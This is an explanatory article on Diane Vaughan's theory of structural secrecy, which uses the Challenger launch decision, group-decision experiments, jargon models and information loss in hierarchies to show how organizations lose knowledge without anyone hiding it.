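# Structural secrecy: how organizations lose knowledge that nobody hides

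## What does the theory of structural secrecy claim?

In the sociology of organizations, structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure can keep the people in charge from understanding what others in the organization know, even though nobody hides anything. The structure consists of its departments, chain of command and dealings with regulators. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, developed the idea most fully in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

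Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters. The boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. Challenger lifted off from Florida on January 28, 1986, at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The O-rings in a booster joint failed, hot gas burned through the booster wall, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

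The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that engineers on the boosters had known for years that O-rings came back from flights eroded. On the night before the launch, some of them had argued that the cold made flying too risky. The commission also found that the top administrators had not grasped how serious the problem was, and it seemed that someone must have kept it from them. The commission largely blamed middle managers for not passing information upward, and the press portrayed these managers as what sociologists call amoral calculators, people who knowingly break rules or risk harm because they expect to gain more than they lose.

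Vaughan began with the same belief. She was collecting cases of organizational misconduct and thought the Challenger accident was a good example. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that in the thirteenth month of the project she checked three of the most controversial rule violations on the commission's list against NASA's written procedures. In all three cases, NASA had followed the rules. She then reconstructed the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Her check of the procedures is strong evidence against rule-breaking but weaker evidence against silence, since a manager can obey every reporting rule and still be glad when a superior asks no questions.

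### Two definitions

If nobody broke the rules to hide the problem, something else must explain why the administrators did not understand it. Vaughan calls that explanation structural secrecy, though her wording of it has changed over the years. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) defines it as "the way that the structure of organizations and their regulatory relations" (their dealings with those who inspect them) "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". *System Effects* (Vaughan, 2005), a chapter that compares the loss of Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, describes "the way that organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from the people "responsible for oversight".

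The 1998 sentence is about organizations in general, and covers both knowing about and understanding a piece of work from outside it. The 2005 sentence is in the past tense, is about one agency, and covers only overseers' failure to see how serious a problem was. It also includes a mechanism in the definition, information dependence, which means that reviewers can judge work only from what the people under review supply. The 1998 paper describes that mechanism too, but as one of many harmful effects.

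Vaughan's wording in her 1996 book on the launch is closer to the broad version. She writes that patterns of information, structure, transactions and regulation "systematically undermine the attempt to know and interpret situations", as quoted by NHS Providers, an association of English health service trusts, in a discussion of poor care. The broad version is more useful for comparing organizations because it leaves open who failed to understand and what they missed.

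### Missing facts and missing seriousness

The broad definitions cover two kinds of loss that are easy to confuse. A fact may never reach the person who needs it, or it may reach them without their seeing how much it matters. For example, a hospital director may never hear that a certain pump has failed three times. Or the director may read about the three failures in a table of forty incidents, each marked "resolved", and not realize how serious they are.

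Challenger involved both a loss of facts and a loss of seriousness. The night before the launch, after a break in the telephone conference, people at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. But "everyone at the agency knew", as Vaughan puts it, about the O-ring erosion and its history. The open question was how they defined the risk, so most of her argument rests on the loss of seriousness.

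Vaughan argues that a known danger can stop looking dangerous because of the order in which the evidence arrives. Some signals were mixed, because engineers made a fix after one flight showed damage, and the next several flights had none. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. When damage later became frequent, the signal became routine, and each repetition made it less alarming. Strong wording could also fail to alarm managers. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if the joint went unrepaired, and the commission read this as a cry of alarm. But "catastrophe" was an official NASA category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same classification as the boosters, so managers who read the memo saw a standard term used in the usual way.

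There is a difficulty here. To say that structure hid the seriousness of the problem from the administrators suggests that somebody lower down had understood it. For most of the period, on Vaughan's own evidence, nobody quite had. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves produced the earlier analyses that found the joints safe enough to fly, and Boisjoly agreed with that judgment until the final night. The administrators, then, received a fairly faithful copy of a judgment that was wrong. What the structure denied them was any means of finding out that it was wrong, since they had no engineering analysis except the one in front of them. (Some things did fall away in transit. The engineers had growing doubts, and contradictory data dropped out as the papers moved up the hierarchy.)

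The distinction matters in practice because, on the last night, better upward communication would have conveyed the engineers' objections, whereas in 1984 it would mostly have conveyed their reassurance. Only someone able to do a separate analysis could have overturned that reassurance.

### The two companions

Structural secrecy is the third of three factors in Vaughan's 1998 paper, and she did not mean it to explain the accident alone. She uses the three together to explain what she calls the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which a group comes to treat repeated departures from expected performance as acceptable.

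The process began in the work group, the engineers and managers who did the technical work on the boosters and made the first assessment of their risk. Nobody expected any damage to the O-rings in flight. When damage appeared in 1981, the group analyzed it, believed it had found and fixed the cause, and accepted the risk. The next flight had no damage, which seemed to confirm the analysis. That decision set a standard for later ones. Each time the group found erosion, it first treated the erosion as a possible danger, then studied it, then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Over the years, the group accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan calls this creation of a shared belief the "production of culture".

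Vaughan uses a similar phrase, the "culture of production", for the wider set of assumptions that made carrying on seem normal. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial cargo on frequent flights. Schedule and cost therefore became part of everyone's ordinary work, alongside an older insistence on rigorous engineering data and newer rules and paperwork. Engineers came to NASA already trained to expect trade-offs between cost and safety, so the pressure did not feel like pressure to do wrong. A manager who had run the booster project at Marshall told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose, while eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

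These two factors explain why the people closest to the boosters kept recommending flight, but not why nobody else stopped them. The agency had safety offices, and before every launch it held the Flight Readiness Review, a formal examination of risk at four levels. The 1998 account's explanation is that structural secrecy kept people outside the work group from overturning the group's view of the risk.

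Vaughan has classified the parts of the theory differently over time. In 1998 and 2004 the normalization of deviance is the result of the three factors, but in 2005 it is one of them. Mixed, weak and routine signals belong to the culture of the work group in the 1998 paper, illustrate structural secrecy in the 2004 article, and come under the normalization of deviance in the 2005 chapter. The first change is mostly a matter of labels, but the second affects what the theory claims. If structural secrecy includes the engineers' own misreading of their evidence, the term covers almost any failure to see a danger, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against it. If it applies only to people outside the group, as in 1998, a record can support or contradict the claim that particular people failed to understand the danger because of how the organization was arranged.

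Another worry is that the theory may be too general. Vaughan attributes the concealment at NASA to "conditions common to all organizations", such as size, hierarchy and the division of labor. But most organizations with those conditions do not lose a spacecraft, and a cause present everywhere cannot explain by itself why one place failed. Vaughan replies that no single factor was enough and that the combination caused the failure. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) compares NASA with American air traffic control, which is also a large hierarchy short of public money but has mostly stayed safe. She attributes much of the difference to open disagreement and negotiation at every level, among controllers who traditionally worked close enough to hear one another. This makes structural secrecy a matter of degree, which seems right, though comparing two agencies with very different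 technologies cannot show how much of the difference comes from structure.

### Why call it secrecy?

Structural secrecy is not secrecy in the ordinary sense of the word, which requires someone to keep the secret. Most scholars of secrecy have used the word in that sense. Georg Simmel, the German sociologist who founded the study of secrecy in the early twentieth century, wrote about deliberate hiding, as did the philosopher Sissela Bok in the 1980s and, more recently, Jana Costas and Christopher Grey, who study secrecy inside organizations.

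Vaughan chose the word "secrecy" because investigators had accused NASA's managers of intentionally hiding bad news, which she calls individual secrecy. Her term "structural secrecy" attributes the problem to the organization's structure instead. The word "secrecy" still fits because an administrator who does not understand a danger is in much the same position whether a subordinate concealed it or the reporting system obscured it.

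Readers tend to assume that structural secrecy involves an intention to hide things. A short note on Vaughan (1996), *The Challenger Launch Decision*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes knowledge scattered among silos and then adds "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", as if people in the silos had been withholding it. NHS Providers quotes the definition correctly but then calls staff behavior a crucial contributor to the problem. Behavior may well contribute, but the theory was meant to explain what happens without any bad behavior.

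### Where the idea came from

Harold Wilensky, an American sociologist who wrote earlier about the same problem, treated secrecy and structural distortion separately. His 1967 book *Organizational Intelligence* is about why leaders so often act on bad information. In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, part of *Organizations* by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, "secrecy" means spies, security rules and covert sources. He discusses the distortions caused by hierarchy, specialization and centralization under other headings.

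Those structural distortions are recognizably Vaughan's subject. They are hard to remove because they come from things an organization needs: specialists for skilled work, a hierarchy to control staff, and a center for coordination. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010), a blog post, quotes a line from the book that "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree" even after a thorough reorganization. However, Wilensky did not separate structure from motive. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a post on the same blog, summarizes his third chapter, in which hierarchy leads people to hide bad news and also leads superiors to undervalue what low-ranking people know. Vaughan took up the structural part and argued that it could cause the harm by itself. She quotes Wilensky's complaint about critics who see "diabolical plots where there is only drift".

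Challenger fits badly with Wilensky's conjecture that urgency improves decisions because people in an emergency ignore rank and talk directly. He contrasted the hurried, successful handling of the Cuban missile crisis with the leisurely planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. The conference on the eve of the Challenger launch was also urgent, but the participants kept to rank and procedure.

The idea that disasters build up slowly came from the British sociologist Barry Turner. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on public inquiry reports and described an "incubation period", often years long, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about safety accumulate "unnoticed or misunderstood". The phrase covers both facts that people miss and facts whose seriousness they miss. In a passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, a scholarly retrospective on his work, Vaughan credits him with seeing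 that an investigator must find out how information was distributed in an organization before the accident. She says her own contribution was to identify how the competitive environment, the organization's structure and transactions, and its regulators shape that distribution.

Vaughan had earlier used nearly the same list to explain crime by organizations. Vaughan (1982), in *Toward Understanding Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, argued that social structure "continuously and systematically generates" lawbreaking by organizations. Vaughan (1983), in *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, developed the argument through the case of a drugstore chain that used computer-generated double billing to take half a million dollars from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people. The company believed the government owed it the money. In that theory, competition pushes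 an organization toward breaking rules, its internal structure provides the opportunity, and regulators systematically fail to deter it.

Vaughan now cites the 1983 book alongside the Challenger study as a source for structural secrecy, so the concept she used to clear NASA's managers of a cover-up goes back to a study of deliberate fraud. Divided work can keep employees from seeing that their legitimate task is part of an illegal scheme, and it can also help the person who designed the scheme avoid detection. Evidence of structural secrecy in an organization therefore doesn't mean that nobody there was lying.

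## How do divided work, specialized language and distance keep knowledge apart?

Knowledge can be lost even between people of equal rank. In a large organization, people in one part can't see most of what happens in the others, and Vaughan attributes this partly to the division of labor, specialized language and distance. She describes these causes more than she tests them. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on what happens when people know different facts, and economists have developed a model of specialized language. Vaughan's evidence on distance consists of observations from NASA.

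### Divided work

When each unit looks after only its own part, there may be nobody who sees a danger created by the combination of parts. Suppose one team at a chemical plant raises the pressure in a pipe, well within what the pipe can bear. Another team replaces the seals with a cheaper type that can easily withstand the old pressure but not the new one. Each team checks its own change and finds it safe, and then the pipe leaks. Neither team hid anything or had any reason to think its change would matter to the other.

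Experiments suggest that getting everyone into a room to pool what they know is a much less effective remedy than one would expect. The experiments use what psychologists call hidden profiles, in which the facts as a whole favor one option but each person's share of them favors another. For example, say three people are choosing between A and B. Seven facts favor A, and four equally convincing facts favor B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two more facts for A that the others don't. So each person sees three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although the group's combined facts favor A.

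Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had university students read about three fictional candidates for student body president and then choose one in groups of four. Each candidate's profile had 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the rest were neutral. In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. In some of these groups, the profiles made B look best to all four members. In others, they favored B for two members and C for the other two. Each group as a whole always had all the facts, and the researchers warned members that others in the group might have different information.

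Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups that had divided facts and reached a decision. Talking did not help, and where the descriptions favored B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner was a candidate who had at least as much support as any rival before anyone spoke. The students had no superiors in the room and nothing to gain by hiding a fact. The groups differed only in which members had read which facts, and an organization's structure decides that sort of thing at work.

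Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, whatever the others do. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four group members know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Common knowledge therefore fills the discussion even if nobody prefers it. Stasser and Titus also point to advocacy. People in a debate expect one another to argue for the candidate they favor, so they tend to mention facts that support their choice. Advocacy is a little closer to a motive for withholding facts, but an advocate who leaves out an awkward one isn't trying to deceive anyone.

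What the students wrote down from memory fitted this account. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided facts recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not recall significantly more of the winner's bad points, which other members could have told them about.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern when they pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study that uses the same kind of task. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided than when everyone had all of them. Adding people doesn't reliably help. Larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on what everyone knows.

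Sharing facts is necessary but often not enough, because people who have already formed a preference seem to judge new facts in its light. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants read partial information about job candidates and then, instead of joining a discussion, read the record of one in which every fact came out. The participants still hardly ever identified the best candidate. A unit that receives another unit's warning may likewise have the fact and still miss its seriousness.

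Disagreement might help, because it gives people a reason to share more of what they know. Stasser and Titus expected this, but the groups they had split between B and C did no better than the groups that leaned toward B. All seven groups that found A when the facts were divided among members had at least two members who favored A from the start. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, later tested 135 groups of three and found that early disagreement did improve decisions. Their result fits Vaughan's view that open argument helps keep air traffic control safe, though disagreeing about job candidates in a laboratory carries none of the risks of contradicting a colleague at work.

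The numbers may not apply to organizations. The students worked from memory, because the researchers had collected the descriptions, and their choice had no important consequences. Engineers have files and usually know who is responsible for what. More importantly, the researchers had arranged the facts to mislead. If they had given each person a share with the same balance as the whole, most members would have preferred A at the start, and the group could have followed the majority. Dividing knowledge does this kind of harm when people's shares favor other options over the best one, whether or not they all favor the same one.

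However, an organization could produce such a lean by accident. Everyone at an airline knows that yesterday's flights landed safely, but only the crew that dealt with an odd vibration knows about it. The good news is then common knowledge, while each warning is known only to a different unit. The leaking pipe is a harder case, because neither the new pressure nor the new seal seemed like a warning until someone put them together, whereas each fact in the experiments pointed toward one candidate even on its own.

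### Specialized language

Even when people pass a fact on, the listener may take it to mean something else. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over Iraq, killing everyone inside. Investigators found no individual guilty. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) take the case from Snook (2000) and blame it partly on incompatible vocabularies. Air Force pilots understood "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore didn't think they were violating the order on aircraft in the zone, and the Air Force pilots didn't expect to meet American helicopters there. The two services also gave opposite meanings to an abbreviation for the area of operations and had different understandings of the rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft.

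It would be natural to call this carelessness. But Crémer and colleagues, who are economists, argue that it often makes sense for units to have separate vocabularies. In their model, one worker meets a problem and describes it to a colleague with a single word, and the colleague must then find out exactly which problem it is. A broad word leaves more possibilities to check and therefore costs more. Nobody can learn more than a fixed number of words. Everyone wants the same outcome, so nobody has a reason to mislead anyone. The average cost of a vocabulary is

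D = Σ pₖ d(nₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that word k comes up, nₖ is the number of kinds of event that the word covers, and d(n) is the cost of checking n possibilities.

Suppose, for example, that two repair units deal with three kinds of fault (leaks, cracks and short circuits), but each can use only two terms. A term's vagueness is the number of kinds of fault it covers. In unit A, 80% of faults are leaks, 10% are cracks and 10% are short circuits. In unit B, 10% are leaks, 10% are cracks and 80% are short circuits. The best vocabulary for unit A is "leak" and "other fault", which has an average vagueness of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Unit B does equally well with "short circuit" and "other fault". But if B has to use A's terms, it must say "other fault" nine times out of ten, and the average vagueness rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9.

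| The two words | Cost for unit A | Cost for unit B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leak" and "other fault" | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.55 |
| "Short circuit" and "other fault" | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| "Crack" and "other fault" | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the units are equally busy, a common vocabulary requires them to check at least 1.55 possibilities per repair on average, compared with 1.2 for separate vocabularies, and one of the two units does all the extra checking. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the units gain by working together. Suppose each repair earns 1 and checking each possibility costs 0.4. A repair then brings in 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.52 with separate vocabularies and 1 − 0.4 × 1.55 = 0.38 with a common one. Cooperation would have to let the units do about 37% more repairs for them to earn as much with a common vocabulary. If checking cost only 0.35, the figure would be about 27%.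 A common vocabulary also adds less checking when the units meet a similar mix of problems. But in the model, units that do very different work and seldom need each other do better with separate vocabularies, even though they can't understand each other.

Vaughan observes that the language of one task can conceal what is going on from people who do another. The model adds an explanation of why well-run organizations would end up that way without anyone wanting to conceal anything.

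Crémer and colleagues also show that an efficient vocabulary has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. This is a safety concern because accidents often begin with something unusual. The example treats every fault as equally important, and an organization that considered the harm each fault could do might give a rare but deadly one its own word. An official word may not be enough, though, since NASA applied the category behind "catastrophe" to so many parts that the word no longer stood out.

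In the model, it is never best for units to share some words and keep others to themselves. Somebody who deals with two units that use different words must learn both sets, and it would be more efficient to let both units use all the words that this person knows. The choice is therefore between one shared vocabulary and two separate ones. The economists admit that this result is too strong, and that real organizations would probably have some mixture. Units with separate vocabularies can also cooperate through a manager who translates for them, but the manager must be paid, and translation adds a step at which meaning can change.

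However, the model doesn't account for what went wrong over Iraq. In the model, listeners know exactly what each word covers, and they keep looking until they find the answer. The pilots thought they already understood the word "aircraft", so they had no reason to ask. An ordinary word with a second meaning is more dangerous than an unfamiliar technical term, which an outsider at least knows to look up, because both sides believe they have understood each other.

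Private vocabularies develop quickly. In *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026) had 93 online teams of five people type messages to work out which abstract shape they all had on their screens, for up to 15 rounds. The median first round took about nine minutes and 100 messages. The median fifteenth round, which only a fifth of the teams reached, took little more than a minute and about 35 messages. Long descriptions of ears and triangles shrank to lists such as "priest, swimmer, kneeler, bunny, sitter". A shared language improved accuracy, especially in teams that used more of this shorthand. The study did not test whether outsiders could understand the messages, but they would probably have struggled with words like "kneeler".

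Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, tested what happens when groups with different habits have to work together. The members of each laboratory "firm" developed their own shorthand for describing pictures to one another. When the researchers then merged pairs of firms, performance fell. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the members of the other firm rather than the difficulty of combining two ways of working. An outsider who finds an organization's language confusing may make the same mistake and blame its people. The drop in performance may not last. Crémer and colleagues cite a later experiment by Munyan and Camerer in which merged groups eventually performed as well as groups that had never merged.

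Vaughan thinks something like this happened to the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. She told Columbia Magazine about reading an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager who had pushed for the launch. She realized that the commission had missed the meaning of terms people at NASA were using, and had therefore misread how the agency made decisions. One example is the commission's alarm at the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's memo. The members' job was to ask questions, but people don't ask about a word they think they know. This is Vaughan's reading of the exchange. A manager under investigation may also use technical terms to avoid a question, and it can be hard to tell a misunderstanding from an evasion in a transcript.

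Jeffrey Loewenstein argued in 2014, against the view of professional vocabularies as barriers, that they also connect units, because people outside a profession borrow its words. Borrowing a word helps only if people also adopt its meaning, since the Army and the Air Force both used the word "aircraft" but meant different things by it. Crémer and colleagues describe a similar case of connection at the Broad Institute, a genomics research center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its biologists, engineers and production staff communicated well within their own groups but could not understand the other groups. In 2002 and 2003 the institute built a common language from the terms of statistical process control, such as "process variability". This allowed it to organize large projects around mixed teams, and managers spent less time on coordination. The evidence is an interview with the institute's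 own director of sequencing operations, so it may be somewhat too favorable, but it shows that organizations can choose to narrow the gap.

### Distance

People who work side by side learn a lot about each other's work without trying. They overhear conversations, notice a colleague looking worried, and see who has stopped coming to meetings. People at another site learn only what someone thinks to tell them.

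Vaughan's main evidence for the effect of distance is the three-site teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at NASA had always presented their launch recommendations face to face in the Flight Readiness Review, but that night they presented by telephone. According to Vaughan, people who normally meet in person lose body language and facial expressions when they confer that way, and they can't see who is in the room, so words and tone of voice have to convey everything.

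She also describes a slower change, in which NASA's own people grew more distant from the hardware. During the Apollo program of the 1960s, the agency did most of its technical work itself and used contractors only occasionally. Under what NASA called the "dirty hands" approach, top administrators as well as technicians stayed in close touch with the technology. In the shuttle years, NASA routinely contracted out work, and many of its engineers became overseers of contractors, with large amounts of paperwork. These engineers were geographically farther from the hardware and no longer did the work themselves, so a video link could show them the hardware but not replace the experience of working on it.

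NASA's history makes it hard to tell how much harm distance did on its own. The people in Utah, Alabama and Florida also had different employers and specialties, and some had authority over others. Any of these differences could have kept them from understanding one another even if they had all worked in one building.

The experiments on divided facts and on jargon give some indirect evidence that being in the same place is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, though they were not designed to measure the effect of distance. Stasser and Titus's students sat together in one room and still failed to pool what they knew. The teams that Reagans and colleagues studied communicated only by text but developed a shared language within an hour. Reagans and colleagues also report, from earlier research, that gaps in a team's communication network slow the growth of a shared language but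 make it more useful once it exists.

But the online teams had an advantage that colleagues at different sites often lack. After every round, the computer showed them whether they had identified the right shape, so a misunderstanding lasted a few minutes at most. Two groups of engineers who misunderstand each other about a rare danger may go years without any sign of it. A puzzled look across the table would be one of the few ways to catch the mistake early, but engineers at different sites can't see each other's faces.

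## What happens to knowledge on its way up a hierarchy?

Managers learn about most of the work below them from reports, and there is far too much of it to read about in full. Suppose a company has 125 workers, every manager has five subordinates, and every monthly report is ten pages long. The workers write 1,250 pages. Their 25 supervisors each read 50 pages and write ten. Five managers do the same with the supervisors' reports, and the director reads the managers' 50 pages. Everyone has a reasonable amount to read and nobody has hidden anything, but the director gets 50 pages instead of 1,250. At each level, someone had to choose what to keep without knowing which details would matter later.

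### Conclusions without their evidence

People reporting up a hierarchy usually pass on the conclusion they drew from the evidence, but not the evidence itself. The organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. The next person takes the conclusion as a fact and draws a further inference from it.

For example, an inspector examines 40 of a bridge's 60 cables and finds no corrosion, but can't reach the other 20. The inspector reports all of this. The supervisor, who has eleven other bridges to cover, writes "no corrosion found", which is true. The manager reads that and writes "bridge in good condition". The director now has a conclusion that nobody has enough evidence for, and doesn't know that 20 cables weren't examined.

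At NASA, the launch procedure required something similar. Before each flight, the engineers and managers responsible for a shuttle component had to find it an "Acceptable Risk", and Vaughan writes that this had them "routinely converting technical uncertainty into certainty". The booster engineers knew that the boosters were working, but not why they worked as they did. The label could convey that the boosters were working, but not that the engineers didn't fully understand why.

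Organizations have to absorb some uncertainty, since a director who studied photographs of every cable would have no time for other work. But readers still need some idea of how far to trust a conclusion. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts' knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is, and can do harm if it makes them too confident.

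People drop doubts when they pass on information, even when they are trying to be faithful and can earn money for it. For *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their messages changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the originals did. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and the economists varied how reliable they sounded by changing details such as the speaker's confidence, credentials and evidence. Other participants then heard either an original forecast or a secondhand version.

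People who heard the original forecasts rated the reliable ones 1.18 standard deviations higher for reliability than the unreliable ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) Among people who heard the forecasts secondhand, the gap was only 0.12, so about 90% of the information about reliability had been lost. Only about a third of the information about the prediction itself was lost. Nearly all the senders passed on something about what the forecast predicted, but only about a third gave any sign of how reliable it was. Even the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability less than 30% of the time, so lack of room doesn't explain the omission.

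When the researchers asked afterward, the senders could still judge how reliable the forecasts were, and they considered reliability as important to pass on as the prediction. When Graeber and colleagues let senders choose whether to be paid for conveying the prediction or its reliability, most chose reliability and expected it to be easier. But it did not come to mind while they were talking. When a reminder to mention both appeared on the screen, senders lost no more information about reliability than about the prediction.

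The senders had no boss and no career at stake, so doubts can disappear without a hierarchy or a motive to hide them. The experiments tested only one spoken retelling, whereas someone writing a report at work can look back at the source. But employees may not get the reminder that helped the senders. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, the economists found that people asking for information almost never asked how reliable it was.

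Graeber and colleagues also cite the case of the 2002 American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A 2014 retrospective from RAND, an American research institute, found that the executive summary left out several of the estimate's qualifiers, and that people treated the draft's conclusions "increasingly definitively" as it went up the chain of command. This fits the experiments, but the government was then making a case for war, so some of the people involved may have had reasons to prefer the firmer wording.

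### Summaries and piles of paper

Sending everyone the full documents may not solve the problem. Vaughan observes that rules meant to spread information widely can leave people knowing less, because people receive so much paper that a lot of it goes unread. The director in the first example would receive 1,250 pages a month, which would take about 42 hours to read at two minutes a page, or a full working week. Wide distribution can also falsely reassure the sender, who may believe that forty people know about a problem because forty people received the document.

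The shuttle had 60 million component parts, and NASA distributed the engineering risk assessments before each launch review. According to Vaughan, the volume of information made many problems harder for senior managers to see, and they came to rely on briefings from the people who had done the work.

Executive summaries reduce how much managers have to read, but information is again lost. Vaughan grants that summaries convey the main points well, but a reader usually can't tell what they leave out. A summary that omits a problem can look the same as a summary of work that had no problem. A manager with a technical background might notice something odd, but technology changes, and keeping up with it takes time away from the manager's main job.

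### What a summary cannot restore

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, sets a limit on what any summary can do. Let X be the state of the world, Y a report about it, and Z a summary of the report. Assume that whoever wrote the summary knew nothing about X except what was in the report. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information between X and Y, is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. This result is the data processing inequality. In words, a summary of a report cannot hold more information about the world than the report.

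The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the report and the summary together reveal about X, depending on which one a person reads first:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given that the reader already knows". Someone who has read the report learns nothing more about X from the summary, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is what the report adds for someone who has read only the summary, and it can't be negative. So I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z). They are equal only if the summary keeps all of the report's information about X.

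A summary may still lose nothing that matters, and a busy director may learn far more from two pages than from a thousand she has no time to read. The inequality stops applying if the summarizer has another source. A supervisor who walked across the bridge last week may be able to write a better report than the inspector's. But nobody can work out from the words "bridge in good condition" that 20 cables went unchecked. The director would have to go back to the inspector's report, the inspector or the bridge. According to Econlib, an economics website, asking for clarification is harder in a bureaucracy because the person who needs the answer doesn't talk directly to the experts.

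### Losses over several levels

Small losses at each level of a hierarchy add up quickly. Suppose a caveat has to pass through four levels, and each level keeps it with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so it is more likely than not to be lost even though each level usually passes it on.

A second reporting chain would help. Suppose a safety office sends its own inspector and reports to the director through four separate levels. The chance that both chains lose the caveat is (1 − 0.41)², or about 0.35, so the director has a 0.65 chance of hearing about it.

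The second chain helps less if it starts from the same first report. There is a 0.2 chance that the author of that report leaves out the caveat, in which case nobody further up can pass it on. If the author includes it, each chain has three levels left and delivers it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. With k chains, the chance that the director hears of it is

0.8 × (1 − 0.488ᵏ)

which gets closer to 0.8 as the number of chains grows but can never exceed it.

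| Number of chains | Fully independent | Same first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

These figures assume that each level's chance of keeping the caveat doesn't depend on what happened at other levels or in other chains, and that nobody restores a lost caveat. They also assume that the director takes the caveat seriously even if only one chain mentions it, which is optimistic when the other four reports are reassuring.

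Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because people in one organization often leave out the same things for the same reasons. They may have the same training, or fill in the same form, which has no space for doubts. In an extreme case, everyone keeps the same 80% of caveats and drops the other 20%, which seem trivial to anyone with the usual training. A single chain then delivers 80% of caveats, much better than the 41% it would deliver if losses were independent, but a second chain adds nothing because it loses the same ones. The number of people in a second chain therefore matters less than whether they look at the work themselves and would notice different things. Researchers have studied two-chain organizations for decades. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used simulations of three to eleven levels to compare dual hierarchies with mentoring and with stronger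 ties between managers and their subordinates.

### How large can an organization grow?

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same kind of multiplication in 1967 to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his account of them at length. Bartlett had people pass stories and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, though the participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In another test, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

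In Williamson's model, each manager supervises s people, and at each step down the hierarchy subordinates carry out only a fraction α of what their superior intends. In a firm with n levels, the workers at the bottom therefore carry out a fraction αⁿ⁻¹ of what the top manager intends. Adding a level multiplies the number of workers by s but multiplies useful output only by αs. If s is 10 and α is 0.9, 1,000 workers under three levels of management do as much useful work as 729 would without any loss. Managers' pay also rises with rank, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

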